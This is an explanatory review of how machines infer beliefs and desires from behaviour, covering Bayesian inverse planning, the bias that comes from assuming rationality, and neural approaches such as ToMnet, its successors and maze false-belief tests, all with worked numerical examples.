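# Learning mental states from behaviour without assuming rationality

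## What it means to infer a mind from behaviour

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and to use them to understand what they do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly in children. In their best-known test, Sally leaves an object in one place and goes out. Anne then moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish where Sally believes the object is from where it actually is. Typically developing children can do this at about age four, according to *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, a review of work in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence.

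Computer scientists face a similar problem. A program has to work out what a person, a robot or another program believes and wants from actions alone. One approach is to assume that the actor plans sensibly, and to reason backwards from the actions to the beliefs and goals that would make them sensible. The other is to fit a neural network to a large amount of behaviour and let it form its own internal summary of the mind behind that behaviour. The first approach is older and has an exact formula. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, still counts its Bayesian form as the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about mental states. He also complains that the field has never agreed on a formal definition of its subject.

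### A small grid

A walker starts on the centre square of a grid seven squares wide and three high. A bakery is at the east end of the middle row and a noodle stall is at the west end, each three steps from the walker, who can step north, south, east or west. The walker is the *agent*, whose behaviour is under study, and the program that watches is the *observer*.

A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by assigning numbers to how good or bad things are for it. In this example, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, and the reward is 0 after that. An agent that wants the bakery does best to walk straight east, for a total of −3. A first step in any other direction wastes one move and requires another to make up for it, so the total is then −5 at best.

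A *policy* gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each situation. For example, one line of a policy might be "From the centre square, go east with probability 0.71 and in each other direction with probability 0.10." The *planner* is the procedure the agent actually uses to turn its reward function into a policy, including any bad habits. An agent with a perfect planner would go east every time in this example. A planner that overrates whatever is close by will produce a different policy from the same reward function.

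That leaves *belief*, the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, which may be false. When the agent can see the whole grid, its belief matches the facts and the observer can ignore the difference. Suppose instead that the agent sees only the squares next to it, and that the bakery has closed for the day. The agent walks two squares east, sees the closed door, turns round and walks five squares west to the noodle stall. If the observer assumes that the agent's belief matches the real grid, the trip makes little sense, because an agent that knew about the closure would not have set off east. An observer that allows for a separate belief can infer that the agent wanted bread, expected the bakery to be open, and settled for noodles.

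### Running the planner backwards

Inverse planning turns this piece of common sense into a calculation. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) explain the name by comparing it to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision must infer the scene from the image. Similarly, planning turns goals into actions, and an observer must infer the goals from the actions.

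The calculation begins with a forward model. For each goal g that the agent might have, the observer computes Q(s, a), the expected value of taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there towards g. In the grid this is simply the total cost with a minus sign. The observer then converts values into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) had already given the rule in this form, calling it a "Boltzmann policy". The assumption that people choose this way is called *Boltzmann rationality*. An action's probability grows exponentially with its expected value, so mistakes are random, and worse mistakes are rarer. The number β controls how rare they are. At β = 0 the agent steps in all four directions equally often, and as β grows it approaches the perfect planner. With β = 1 and the bakery as the goal, the step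 east has a value of −3 and every other step has a value of −5. Each wrong direction is therefore less likely than the right one by a factor of e², about 7.4, which gives the 0.71 and 0.10 above.

Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g)

Here P(g) is the prior, the probability that the observer gives each goal before the agent has moved. Say it is one half for each shop. The agent steps east. An agent heading for the bakery takes that step with probability 0.71, and one heading for the noodle shop takes it with probability 0.10, so the observer's probability for the bakery rises to 88%. A second step east multiplies the odds by 7.4 again and raises the probability to 98%. If the observer had assumed a clumsier agent, with β = 0.5, the same two steps would have raised the probability only to 88%, because a clumsy agent's steps are weaker evidence of where it is going.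 The observer can also predict the agent's next action by working out how likely each action is under each goal, then averaging across goals, weighted by their new probabilities.

The trip to the closed bakery shows what happens when the forward model is missing a part. If the observer assumes the agent knows the bakery is closed, the only possible goal left is the noodle stall. An agent heading for the noodle stall would take two steps east with a probability of less than 1%, so the observer has to explain the steps as two unlikely slips.

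*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a closely related term. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, and the inverse problem is to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. Baker and colleagues use both terms and take this one from Ng and Russell (2000). Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, treat theory of mind in this tradition as the same problem, in which the observer infers what an agent values by assuming that its actions came from an optimal policy, given its beliefs.

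### How closely the method matches human observers

In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues used a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Sixteen participants watched short animations of an agent moving through the grid and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused. Their ratings followed the model's logic, including its less obvious consequences. For example, when the agent walked round a wall that had a gap, participants gave a lower rating to the goal that the agent could have reached by a shorter route through the gap.

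The researchers compared several assumptions about goals. A model in which the agent has one fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82, and a model in which the agent can change goals reached 0.97. But a crude rule based only on the latest step reached 0.96. On most paths the latest step points toward the goal, so the changing-goal model's advantage came from a small set of scenes where that step was ambiguous but the earlier route made the goal clear.

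The single-goal model matched people's ratings best at β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model at β = 2. With one fixed goal, a detour can only be a mistake, so the single-goal model needed a lower β, meaning a much more careless agent, to fit the same ratings. β measures the agent's carelessness only if the rest of the planner is right. Otherwise it also reflects whatever the designers left out.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended the method to agents who see only part of the grid. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and round a building to a parking spot he could not see before, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find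 a Mexican truck behind the building, though there is none in the scene.

To reach the same conclusion, the model represents the student's belief as a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks. At each step it computes what he can see, updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and plans from the updated belief using the same exponential rule as before. The observer inverts this process to infer a joint probability for what the student saw, believed and wanted. The inference must be joint because the same walk round the building can reflect a strong liking for Mexican food and little confidence of finding it, or a mild liking and near certainty.

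The researchers compared this full model across 73 scenarios with two cut-down versions and with a rule that maps the direction of movement directly onto the ratings. The correlations with people's judgements were as follows.

| Model | What the agent wants | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Belief always equals the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
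| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model also became worse at judging desires without a separate belief, which supports joint inference. The last row counts against this, since a cue rule that didn't represent mental states did as well on beliefs as the full model. The researchers answer that the cue rule's predictions formed two clusters with little variation within each, and that the rule needed new weights for each experiment. In a second experiment, where participants had to infer the positions of food carts that only the agent could see, the cue rule dropped to 0.61 while the full model stayed at 0.91.

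All of these figures measure agreement with human observers. The agents were shapes moving along scripted paths and had no real desires, so a high correlation shows that the model's inferences resemble people's, not that they are correct. The choice of scenarios also favoured the method, since the 2017 team produced 78 and dropped five because they did not fit a rational agent. In 2009, Baker and colleagues had acknowledged that human action may be irrational in many situations, but suggested that people might navigate a space near-optimally. People are less likely to make near-optimal decisions about diet, money and deadlines.

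### Random error and systematic bias

Boltzmann rationality allows for error, but only if the error is random. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe rationality with some randomness as a common assumption in systems that interact with people, and add that the assumption of rationality is false. From the 1970s on, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many violations of it. These are often *systematic biases*, deviations from rational choice that recur in the same direction and do not average out. For example, someone who overrates small chances of a large prize will buy too many lottery tickets year after year.

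A numerical example shows why this distinction matters to an observer. Suppose a person prefers a proper meal some way off to a snack close at hand by 1 unit of utility. If the person's only failing were Boltzmann noise with β = 1, they would choose the meal 73% of the time, and an observer that assumed the same β would recover the difference of 1 from enough choices. If the person were noisier, with β = 0.5, they would choose the meal 62% of the time. The observer, still assuming β = 1, would then estimate the difference at 0.5, which is too small, but would still correctly infer that the person prefers the meal.

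Now suppose the person is biased towards the snack because it is near, and this pull is worth 2.39 units at the moment of choice. The snack is then ahead by 1.39, so the person takes it 80% of the time. The observer doesn't know about the pull and sees only that the person chooses the snack by four to one. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, it infers that the snack is better by ln 4, or about 1.39, when it is actually worse by 1.

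More data does not correct the observer's estimate, which converges on 1.39. Its standard error is about 0.25 after 100 choices and about 0.025 after 10,000. If the observer compares the hypotheses "the snack is better by 1.39" and "the meal is better by 1", ten typical choices favour the first, which is false, by about 460 to 1. Adjusting β does not fix this either. A lower β makes the inferred difference larger and a higher β makes it smaller, but for any positive β the observer infers that the option the person takes more often is the better one. This is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the planner that the observer assumes and the one that the agent uses.

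The mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because the observer correctly predicts that the person will choose the snack 80% of the time. Its predictions fail only when the situation changes. If the person orders in the morning for the evening, neither option is near enough to tempt them, and they choose the meal 73% of the time. The observer still expects them to choose it only 20% of the time.

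This matters for value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people really want. A household assistant that learned a person's tastes by assuming they act rationally would fill the kitchen with snacks, and a longer record of their behaviour would only make it more confident that they wanted them. It would need a better model of the planner, perhaps one in which people are drawn to whatever is nearby or can only plan so far ahead. But someone has to know which bias to include, and an impossibility theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot determine how much of it comes from the planner and how much from the reward function.

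### Letting a network form the summary

Inverse planning is also hard to scale. The modeller has to list the possible goals and beliefs in advance and solve a planning problem for each. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that optimal planning is intractable in general for an agent that sees only part of its environment, and Gelpí and colleagues note that such models have problems when there are many hypotheses or actions.

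The alternative begins with training a neural network to predict an agent's next action. A designer collects many episodes of behaviour and feeds the early part of each into the network, which outputs a probability for every possible next action. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the action the agent took. The result is a *black-box model*, which has no built-in account of goals, beliefs or planning.

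Between input and output, the network turns the agent's history into a vector, a list of numbers. Two walkers may stand on the same square of the grid, one on the way to the bakery and the other to the noodle stall. Their next steps will differ, so a network that predicts both of them well must give their histories different vectors. Its designers don't need to specify that agents have goals. The vector can stand for a mental state in the sense that it carries whatever information about the agent improves the prediction. ToMnet, a 2018 network by Rabinowitz and colleagues, is the standard example.

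In the snack example, the bias would not be a problem for such a network. Trained on choices made on the spot and on orders placed in the morning, it could learn to predict 80% snacks in the first case and 73% meals in the second. It would not get the sign of the preference wrong, because it does not output a preference at all. Somebody would have to interpret its predictions to infer what the person wants, since nothing in its vectors marks the morning order as the one that reflects this.

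A network without an explicit model of rationality still has assumptions built in, some of them in its architecture. A network that receives only the agent's latest step cannot use the route that led up to it, which is the same limitation that held back the crude rule in the 2009 experiments. Other built-in preferences for one kind of pattern over another, known as inductive biases, matter most when data are scarce. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With about 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. The theories' assumptions were partly wrong, but they had helped make up for the lack of data.

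The choice of training population builds in assumptions too. If every walker in the training data goes straight to its goal, the network has no examples from which to learn what a detour indicates, and its inferences about a walker who dawdles are unpredictable. Gelpí and colleagues also repeat a concern that deep learning systems may solve theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting regularities in the tests that have little to do with minds. In their own hybrid system, a language model proposes hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule then combines the estimates. In one test with an agent looking for a restaurant, the hybrid gave the best-fitting of 20 hypotheses a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when the same language model answered directly. The language model replaces a hand-written planner, so the system's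 assumptions about how people act come from the model's training text and are much harder to inspect than a β.

The last set of assumptions comes from the labels. Inferring a belief from a vector requires examples in which the belief is already known. For simulated agents, the programmer can look it up, having written the planner and chosen what the agent could see. For people, the only labels are self-reports and other people's judgements, and the maze and food-truck experiments suggest that those judgements already rely on the assumption that the person is acting rationally.

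## How a network learns to model agents from their trajectories

Labels for beliefs are hard to get, but a record of behaviour already contains labels for actions, because each action the agent took is the correct prediction for that step. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues used these labels in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) to train ToMnet, a neural network that predicts the behaviour of agents that were not in its training data. Many later systems borrow parts of ToMnet's design.

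A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. For each training example, ToMnet receives one agent's trajectories from a few past episodes, the first part of its trajectory in a new maze, and the agent's current situation. It must predict what the agent does from there. The input includes the whole maze and every action, but not the agent's reward function, its policy or any label that identifies it.

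### Three networks trained as one

The *character net* converts each past episode into a vector, and ToMnet adds the vectors up:

e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + … + f(episode n)

The character net applies the same function f to every episode and adds up the outputs, so it can handle any number of episodes and their order makes no difference. The total, called the *character embedding*, summarises the agent's lasting traits in only two or eight numbers.

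The *mental state net* takes the character embedding and the current episode so far, and outputs a *mental-state embedding*, which summarises the agent's present state of mind. For example, the walker set off for the bakery, found it closed and turned back. If three earlier trips had ended at the bakery, the character embedding would encode a taste for bread. The U-turn belongs to the current episode, so only the mental-state embedding can encode that the walker is now heading for the noodle stall.

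The *prediction net* combines both embeddings with the agent's current situation. It outputs a probability for each possible next action and, for each object in the maze, a probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode, which an agent does by stepping on it. It also outputs a *successor representation*, a map of where the agent will spend its time, in which later visits count for less:

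SR(s) = (1/Z) × Σₖ γᵏ × [1 if the agent is on square s after k steps, otherwise 0]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later visits lose weight, and Z makes the map's values add up to 1. Suppose a walker three steps from the bakery goes straight there. With γ = 0.5, the map gives 53% to the walker's starting square and 27%, 13% and 7% to the next three. With γ = 0.99, each of the four squares gets about a quarter. ToMnet predicts the map for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so it has to forecast both the next few steps and the whole route.

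Training compares these outputs with what happened. For actions, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action the agent took. A probability of 0.71 gives a loss of 0.34, and a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.3. The losses for objects and for the map work similarly, and all three count equally. Training is *end-to-end*, meaning that it adjusts the weights of all three networks together to reduce the total loss. The character net can lower the loss only by putting information into the embedding that the prediction net can use. For every experiment except the simplest, Rabinowitz and colleagues ran two million updates on batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in all.

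### A prior in the weights and a posterior in the embedding

ToMnet is tested on new agents whose behaviour does not change its weights, so it can't store their habits there, as a network trained on a single agent could. Its training is *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, because it can only improve how the network turns a few episodes of an unfamiliar agent into a useful embedding.

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the result in Bayesian terms. The weights act as a prior over agents, holding what the training agents have in common, and the character embedding acts as a posterior, holding what the observed episodes add about this agent. With no past episodes, the embedding is zero and the predictions come from the prior alone.

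The same arrangement makes inference fast. Inverse planning has to solve its planning problems afresh for each agent, while a trained ToMnet needs only a single forward pass, one run of the computation from input to output. This is called *amortised inference*, after the accounting practice of spreading a large initial cost over many later uses. Here, the work of training on the 32 million examples is done once and used for every later inference. The resulting inferences are approximate, and are reliable only for agents like those in the training data.

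### Random agents and an exact answer

Rabinowitz and colleagues showed how close the approximation can be using simple agents that have no goals and choose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities. They drew each agent's probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate sets of numbers that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how uneven the probabilities tend to be. At α = 0.01, nearly every agent repeats one action almost all the time, while at α = 3, most agents mix all five. The researchers call the agents drawn with a given α a species.

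For a known α, Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction. If an agent has acted n times and gone left on k of them, the probability that it goes left next is

P(left) = (α + k) / (5α + n)

Before any observation, the probability of "left" is 0.2 for both species. After one sighting of "left", it is (α + 1)/(5α + 1), which is 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3. After five sightings in a row, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40. The difference comes entirely from the prior, since the evidence is the same for both species.

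The researchers did not give ToMnet the formula or the value of α. For each species, they trained a separate network on 1,000 sampled agents, with up to ten observed actions per agent. They left out the mental state net, and the character net used a recurrent network, which processes the observed actions one at a time, instead of summing. The resulting probabilities came close to the Bayes-optimal ones. A two-number embedding arranged the agents by how often they had taken each action, and these counts are all the formula needs besides α. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not find this surprising, given earlier theoretical results on meta-learning. They offer it as evidence that the first step in modelling another agent is an ordinary inference problem.

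The networks predicted less well when the researchers tested them on a different species, and the formula shows how large the error can be. After seeing one "left", a network that has learned the prior for α = 0.01 assigns a combined probability of only 4% to the other four actions. Agents with α = 3 take one of those four actions next 75% of the time.

Training on both species together removes much of this problem. Suppose the two are equally common. Both start with a 0.2 probability of choosing "left", so one "left" doesn't reveal the species. The best prediction for another "left" is therefore about 0.61, midway between 0.96 for the repetitive species and 0.25 for the more erratic one. If the second action is "left", the agent is probably from the repetitive species, and the prediction for a third rises to 0.84. If the second action is "up", the agent is about 95% likely to be from the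 more erratic species. The network trained on a mixture learned to adapt its predictions in this way, though no input named the species.

### Agents with goals

The next agents sought rewards in mazes of 11 by 11 squares, with up to four random walls and four objects in random places. Consuming an object ended the episode and earned a reward that depended on the agent. The researchers sampled each agent's rewards so that one object held nearly all the value. Agents lost 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for each collision with a wall. They planned by *value iteration*, an algorithm that computes the value of each square from the values of its neighbours and repeats until the values stop changing. The resulting policy is optimal for the agent's reward function.

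After seeing an agent's full trajectory in one past maze, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that broadly matched what the agent did there. In a harder version, the network saw only one move from each of up to ten past mazes, and its predictions improved with more moves. Even with no past moves it did better than chance, because some behaviour is common to the whole species. For example, all agents move out of corners, and an agent walled in with one object will take it even if it dislikes that object, because waiting carries a larger penalty.

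The researchers then raised the penalty for each move from 0.01 to 0.5 for 20% of the agents. A ten-square detour takes 0.1 off an ordinary agent's reward, which is little when its favourite object is worth nearly 1. The same detour takes 5 off a high-penalty agent's reward, so these agents generally take the closest object. An observer who sees an agent walk past nearer objects to reach an orange one can be confident that it will go for orange again. If the agent takes the nearest object, a green one, the observer learns much less. An ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest of four objects about a quarter of the time, so the probability that this agent is a high-penalty one rises from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 50%. ToMnet's predictions were consistent with this reasoning. After the long detour, it predicted that the agent would go for orange from any starting point. After the short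 trip, it mostly predicted that the agent would take whatever was nearby.

The training objective does not include reward functions. But when the researchers restricted the character embedding to two numbers, it grouped the agents by favourite object, even when the network was trained only to predict the next action. This is the paper's clearest case of a network forming something like a representation of desire on its own. It is also an easy case, because the agents all had the same planner and differed only in their rewards, so any summary of how they differed had to be a summary of their preferences. If the planners had also varied, the embedding could have mixed preference with bias, because predictive training does not require the network to separate the two.

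### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Rabinowitz and colleagues next modelled agents whose policies were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error over more than 100 million steps. To earn the full reward, an agent had to visit a subgoal square and then consume its preferred object. Blind agents had a memory but received only their own previous action and reward. Sighted agents without memory reacted only to the five-by-five window of squares around them. The remaining agents had both the window and a memory.

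The training set contained 120 of these agents, and the researchers held out another 120 for testing. Each set came from only 30 separately trained networks, because the researchers made four agents from each network by swapping its object inputs. For instance, an agent that had sought the blue object now sought the pink one. The test agents belonged to the same three species as the training agents, but their networks were trained from different random starting points.

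By removing parts of ToMnet, the researchers measured what each embedding contributes. These are the losses on the held-out agents, where lower is better:

| Parts in use | Next action | Objects consumed | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

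A network that always gave the five actions equal probability would have an action loss of 1.61. A loss of 1.12 means that the network typically gave the action the agent took a probability of 0.33, and a loss of 0.73 means a probability of 0.48. The character net accounts for most of the improvement in predicting which object the agent will consume, as one would expect if the agent's choice depends mainly on a lasting preference. For predicting the next action, each embedding adds information that the other lacks.

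In another test, the full network received character embeddings that belonged to other agents. The action loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than assigning every action equal probability. This shows that the prediction net relies heavily on the embedding's information about the individual agent, but not that the embedding represents character in any richer sense.

### Making the embedding legible

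An embedding of two numbers was too small for these agents, and the network trained poorly. With eight numbers it predicted well, but the researchers could find no structure in the embeddings. They suspected that the prediction net was deep enough to interpret almost any embedding and that nothing in the training favoured a clearly organised one.

They solved this with an *information bottleneck*, which charges the network for the information it stores. The character net no longer outputs eight exact numbers. It outputs eight bell curves, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the prediction net receives a random draw from each. For every curve, training adds a penalty for departing from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

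penalty = β × ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A curve that matches the standard one adds no penalty to the loss and carries no information about the agent. A curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 places the agent quite precisely and adds a penalty of 3.8β. The researchers raised β gradually from 0 to 0.01, where this penalty is 0.038. Training keeps a dimension informative if doing so lowers the prediction loss by more than the penalty, and returns the other dimensions to the standard curve.

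Four of the eight dimensions stayed at the standard curve. Two others separated the three species, and the remaining two separated the preferred objects. For blind agents, the two preference dimensions also stayed at the standard curve. An agent that cannot see the objects cannot show a preference among them, so its behaviour gave the network no preference to store.

In the bottleneck, the sighted agents without memory also fell into two clusters. Agents in one cluster explored mazes clockwise and those in the other anticlockwise, which the researchers had not known until they compared ToMnet's predictions at the centres of the clusters. These are the left-hand and right-hand rules for getting through a maze, in which a walker follows the wall with one hand on it. The rules need no memory, which explains why agents without memory would settle on them.

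An inverse planner with a list of possible goals could not have found this difference, because both kinds of wall-follower may want the same object and differ in how they search for it. ToMnet learned the difference because it helped to predict the next step. But the network only produced two clusters. The researchers recognised the rules behind them by looking at maps of predicted movements in a maze small enough to take in at a glance.

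### No human agents

All the agents in these experiments were artificial. The random agents had no goals, and value iteration gave the goal-directed agents optimal policies, including those penalised heavily for moving. The rest were trained networks, and they were competent partly because the researchers kept only the 20 highest-scoring of the 33 they trained in each condition. The paper's experiments on false beliefs used the same kind of trained agent.

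The trained agents did have habits of their own. Apart from the wall-following, Rabinowitz and colleagues noticed that agents with a wide view were often slow to react when an object suddenly appeared beside them. ToMnet can therefore learn some regular departures from optimal behaviour. The paper does not test whether it can learn the ones that psychologists have documented in people, or compare its inferences with human judgements, as Baker and colleagues had done for inverse planning.

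"Machine Theory of Mind" also acknowledges the limits that all of the mazes were small grids and that ToMnet could see them in full, so it never had to model an agent that could see something the network could not.

### What later systems changed

In ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to the prediction net. The later paper *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a separate network, called a hypernetwork, to compute the prediction net's weights from the embedding. Each agent therefore gets its own version of the prediction net. The reason for this is easiest to see when the situation, x, and the agent's character, c, are single numbers. A layer that takes both as inputs starts by computing a weighted sum, ax + bc, in which x has the same effect for every agent. A layer whose weight depends on character computes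 something like (ac)x, so the same situation can have opposite effects on two agents.

The 32 scripted agents looked for a key and a door in their favourite colour. Some searched at random, and others guessed a location and went to check it. The new design predicted the guessing agents' current subplan (find, go to or pick up) with 82.1% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for ToMnet. It predicted their next action with 60.5% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for ToMnet, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Both networks were trained with subplan labels, which a plain record of behaviour would not include.

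The order of training affected accuracy much more than the architecture did. When ToMnet trained on all types of agent mixed together, it predicted the subplans of the random searchers with 88.1% accuracy. When it trained on one type at a time, starting with the random searchers, its final accuracy on them was 36.6%. The new design's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 47.3% under the same change. A prior stored in the weights can be overwritten by later training. An observer that meets one kind of person for a month and another kind the next month would be training under these conditions.

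*Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) replaces the single summary with a memory of the agent's past trajectories, and uses events from the current episode to retrieve the relevant ones. The system can therefore select what to use during the episode, instead of compressing the past into a fixed embedding before anyone knows which parts will matter. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) represents an agent as a program inferred from its behaviour, which a person can in principle read line by line. Its tests include recorded human gameplay as well as scripted agents. Chuang and colleagues' ToMnet+, described in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), infers an agent's social network from its past trajectories and uses it to predict whom the agent will turn to for support.

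In a second line of work, the observer is a teammate of the agents it models. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) trains a version of ToMnet for members of a team in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make and serve soup. Each observer has only its own partial view, and it takes its own role as an extra input because a teammate's behaviour depends partly on who is working with it. The two embeddings then guide a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plan for the whole team.

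ToMCAT averages the vectors from past episodes, while ToMnet adds them. An average stays on the same scale however many episodes there are, but it doesn't show how many there were. If each sighting of "left" produces the same vector, the average is the same after one sighting as after ten, although for random agents with α = 3 the correct prediction for "left" is 0.25 after one and 0.52 after ten. This didn't matter in ToMCAT's training because every example had four past episodes.

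The fixed number of past episodes later caused problems. With four past episodes of a teammate, ToMCAT agents earned an average of 23.5 points per episode, a little over one soup, while agents whose planner had no information about the team earned 10.9. Pairs of agents that had trained together earned 42.0. Without past episodes, ToMCAT agents had to build the character embedding from the first half of the current episode, and their score fell to 12.5. An agent that planned from its own role alone earned 14.2, though the margins of error for these two scores overlap. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the lack of training with teammates who had no past episodes. They used only simulated teammates and left human data to future work.

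Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also used Overcooked, but replaced the character embedding with a choice among a few clusters of partners. They grouped ten simulated partners into these clusters, treating two partners as similar if each could work with the other's usual teammate without losing many points. For each cluster, they trained a cooperating policy and a recurrent network that predicts the partner's intentions. They also trained a general network to predict intentions across all clusters. With a new partner, the system finds the cluster network whose predictions stay closest to the general network's and switches to that cluster's policy.

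This approach matched or beat a single all-purpose policy in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. The networks needed labels from the simulator for 44 possible intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. When Ni and colleagues trained them to predict the six basic actions instead, the average score was only slightly lower. This is encouraging for learning from people, because their actions are much easier to record than their intentions.

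*Latent Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a loosely related method for robots, in which one arm's network predicts another arm's internal embedding from what both can observe. The designers can look up that embedding in the other arm's network, but they could not do the same for a person's mental state.

### Amortised inference with a planner in the training

Amortised inference can still use a planner. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name an agent's likely goals in a single pass, and used a planner to score the answers. They object that networks trained to predict actions never explicitly learn to infer the mental states that caused those actions. They also list ToMnet among methods that need costly mental-state labels, although its basic predictions need only recorded behaviour.

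In their method, the model observes some actions, proposes several hypotheses mᵢ about the agent's mental state, and gives each a probability qᵢ. Its reward is

R = Σ qᵢ [ln P(actions | mᵢ) + ln P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

The first sum favours hypotheses that are plausible in advance and make the observed actions likely. The second term rewards spreading probability over several hypotheses. After the walker on the small grid takes one step east, with the same likelihoods (0.71 and 0.10) and even prior as before, complete certainty about the bakery scores −1.03 and an even split scores −1.34. The best score, −0.91, comes from giving the bakery a probability of 88%, the same answer as Bayes' rule gave. The reward therefore trains the model towards the conclusions of inverse planning without requiring it to do the calculation each time.

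Zhang and colleagues tested this with a helper that watches an agent in a grid world and tries to speed up its task. Help from a small language model sped up the task by 1.4% before training and 23.0% after, with roughly the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues left two methods that search through hypotheses during use out of the assistance tests because they were too slow. In a simulated household, removing the term that rewards spreading probability across goals cut the speedup from 19.1% to 5.2%, because the model committed to one goal too early.

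P(actions | mᵢ) reintroduces assumptions about how people act. A planner supplies this probability in the grid world, and another language model supplies it in the household. If the planner leaves out a bias that people have, training will reward the wrong hypotheses, and the trained model, though faster than inverse planning, will make the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested their system with twelve people, who completed four simulated household tasks. The trained model's help made them 19.7% faster, with a standard error of 6.3 points, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. The tasks came from the researchers' test set, so the experiment shows that the system can recognise a household goal from human actions. It did not include people whose choices run against what they want, like the person who keeps taking the snack.

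## How beliefs and other hidden states are read out of the network

For the trained agents in the maze, ToMnet's mental-state embedding is a block of 3,872 numbers (11 by 11 by 32). If an agent wrongly believes that the blue object is still where it last saw it, the block may contain a trace of that belief, but none of the numbers is labelled. Researchers have tried four ways to infer an agent's beliefs from such numbers. They have tested whether the network's predictions fit the belief, trained the network to output beliefs, trained it on simulated agents whose hidden states they already knew, and used a network small enough to work out what each number does.

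### A Sally-Anne test in a maze

Rabinowitz and colleagues started with ToMnet's predictions. In the subgoal task, the four other objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly swapping places when the agent stepped on the subgoal. The agents had a five-by-five window, so they saw only changes within two squares. After an unseen swap, an agent would still head for the place where it had last seen its favourite object. ToMnet received the whole maze, including the swap, so it could predict this mistake only by keeping what the agent had seen separate from the real layout. The researchers trained it on 40 agents with both sight and memory and tested it on 40 others.

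This version of ToMnet had no output for beliefs. Psychologists have a similar problem with infants and apes, who cannot say what they think someone else believes, and get round it by measuring where they look in anticipation. Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise measured what ToMnet predicted the agent would do. In hand-built scenes, the agent passed its favourite object, walked away from it to the subgoal, and then had to choose whether to turn back to the left. The measure was how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

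reduction = [P(left | no swap) − P(left | swap)] / P(left | no swap)

When the walk to the subgoal was short, the object's old position was still in view, and a swap made the agents much less likely to turn back. If an agent turned back with probability 0.8 without a swap and 0.2 after one, for example, that would be a 75% reduction. When the walk was longer, the agents did not see the swap and turned back as often as they did without a swap. ToMnet predicted both results.

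The researchers then checked swaps in randomly generated mazes, comparing each agent's action probabilities with and without the swap. ToMnet's predictions were less exact here. The agents' next steps did not change when a swap was out of view, but ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. It had learned roughly, but not exactly, how far the agents could see. It correctly predicted that agents that had missed a swap would change course once they discovered it. The pattern was clearer when ToMnet trained on agents with windows of different sizes, even though it then had to work out from past episodes how far each agent could see.

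The researchers were most surprised that a ToMnet trained only on episodes without swaps showed the same pattern in its predictions on the swap tests. One plausible explanation is that ordinary episodes already contain the necessary evidence. A maze often has objects the agent has not yet seen, and these cannot affect its next step, while objects it has seen can. A network that predicts the agent well must therefore give weight to what has been in the agent's window, so a swap outside the window makes little difference to its predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the result to the network's experience of watching competent agents with limited sight, not to any special feature of the architecture.

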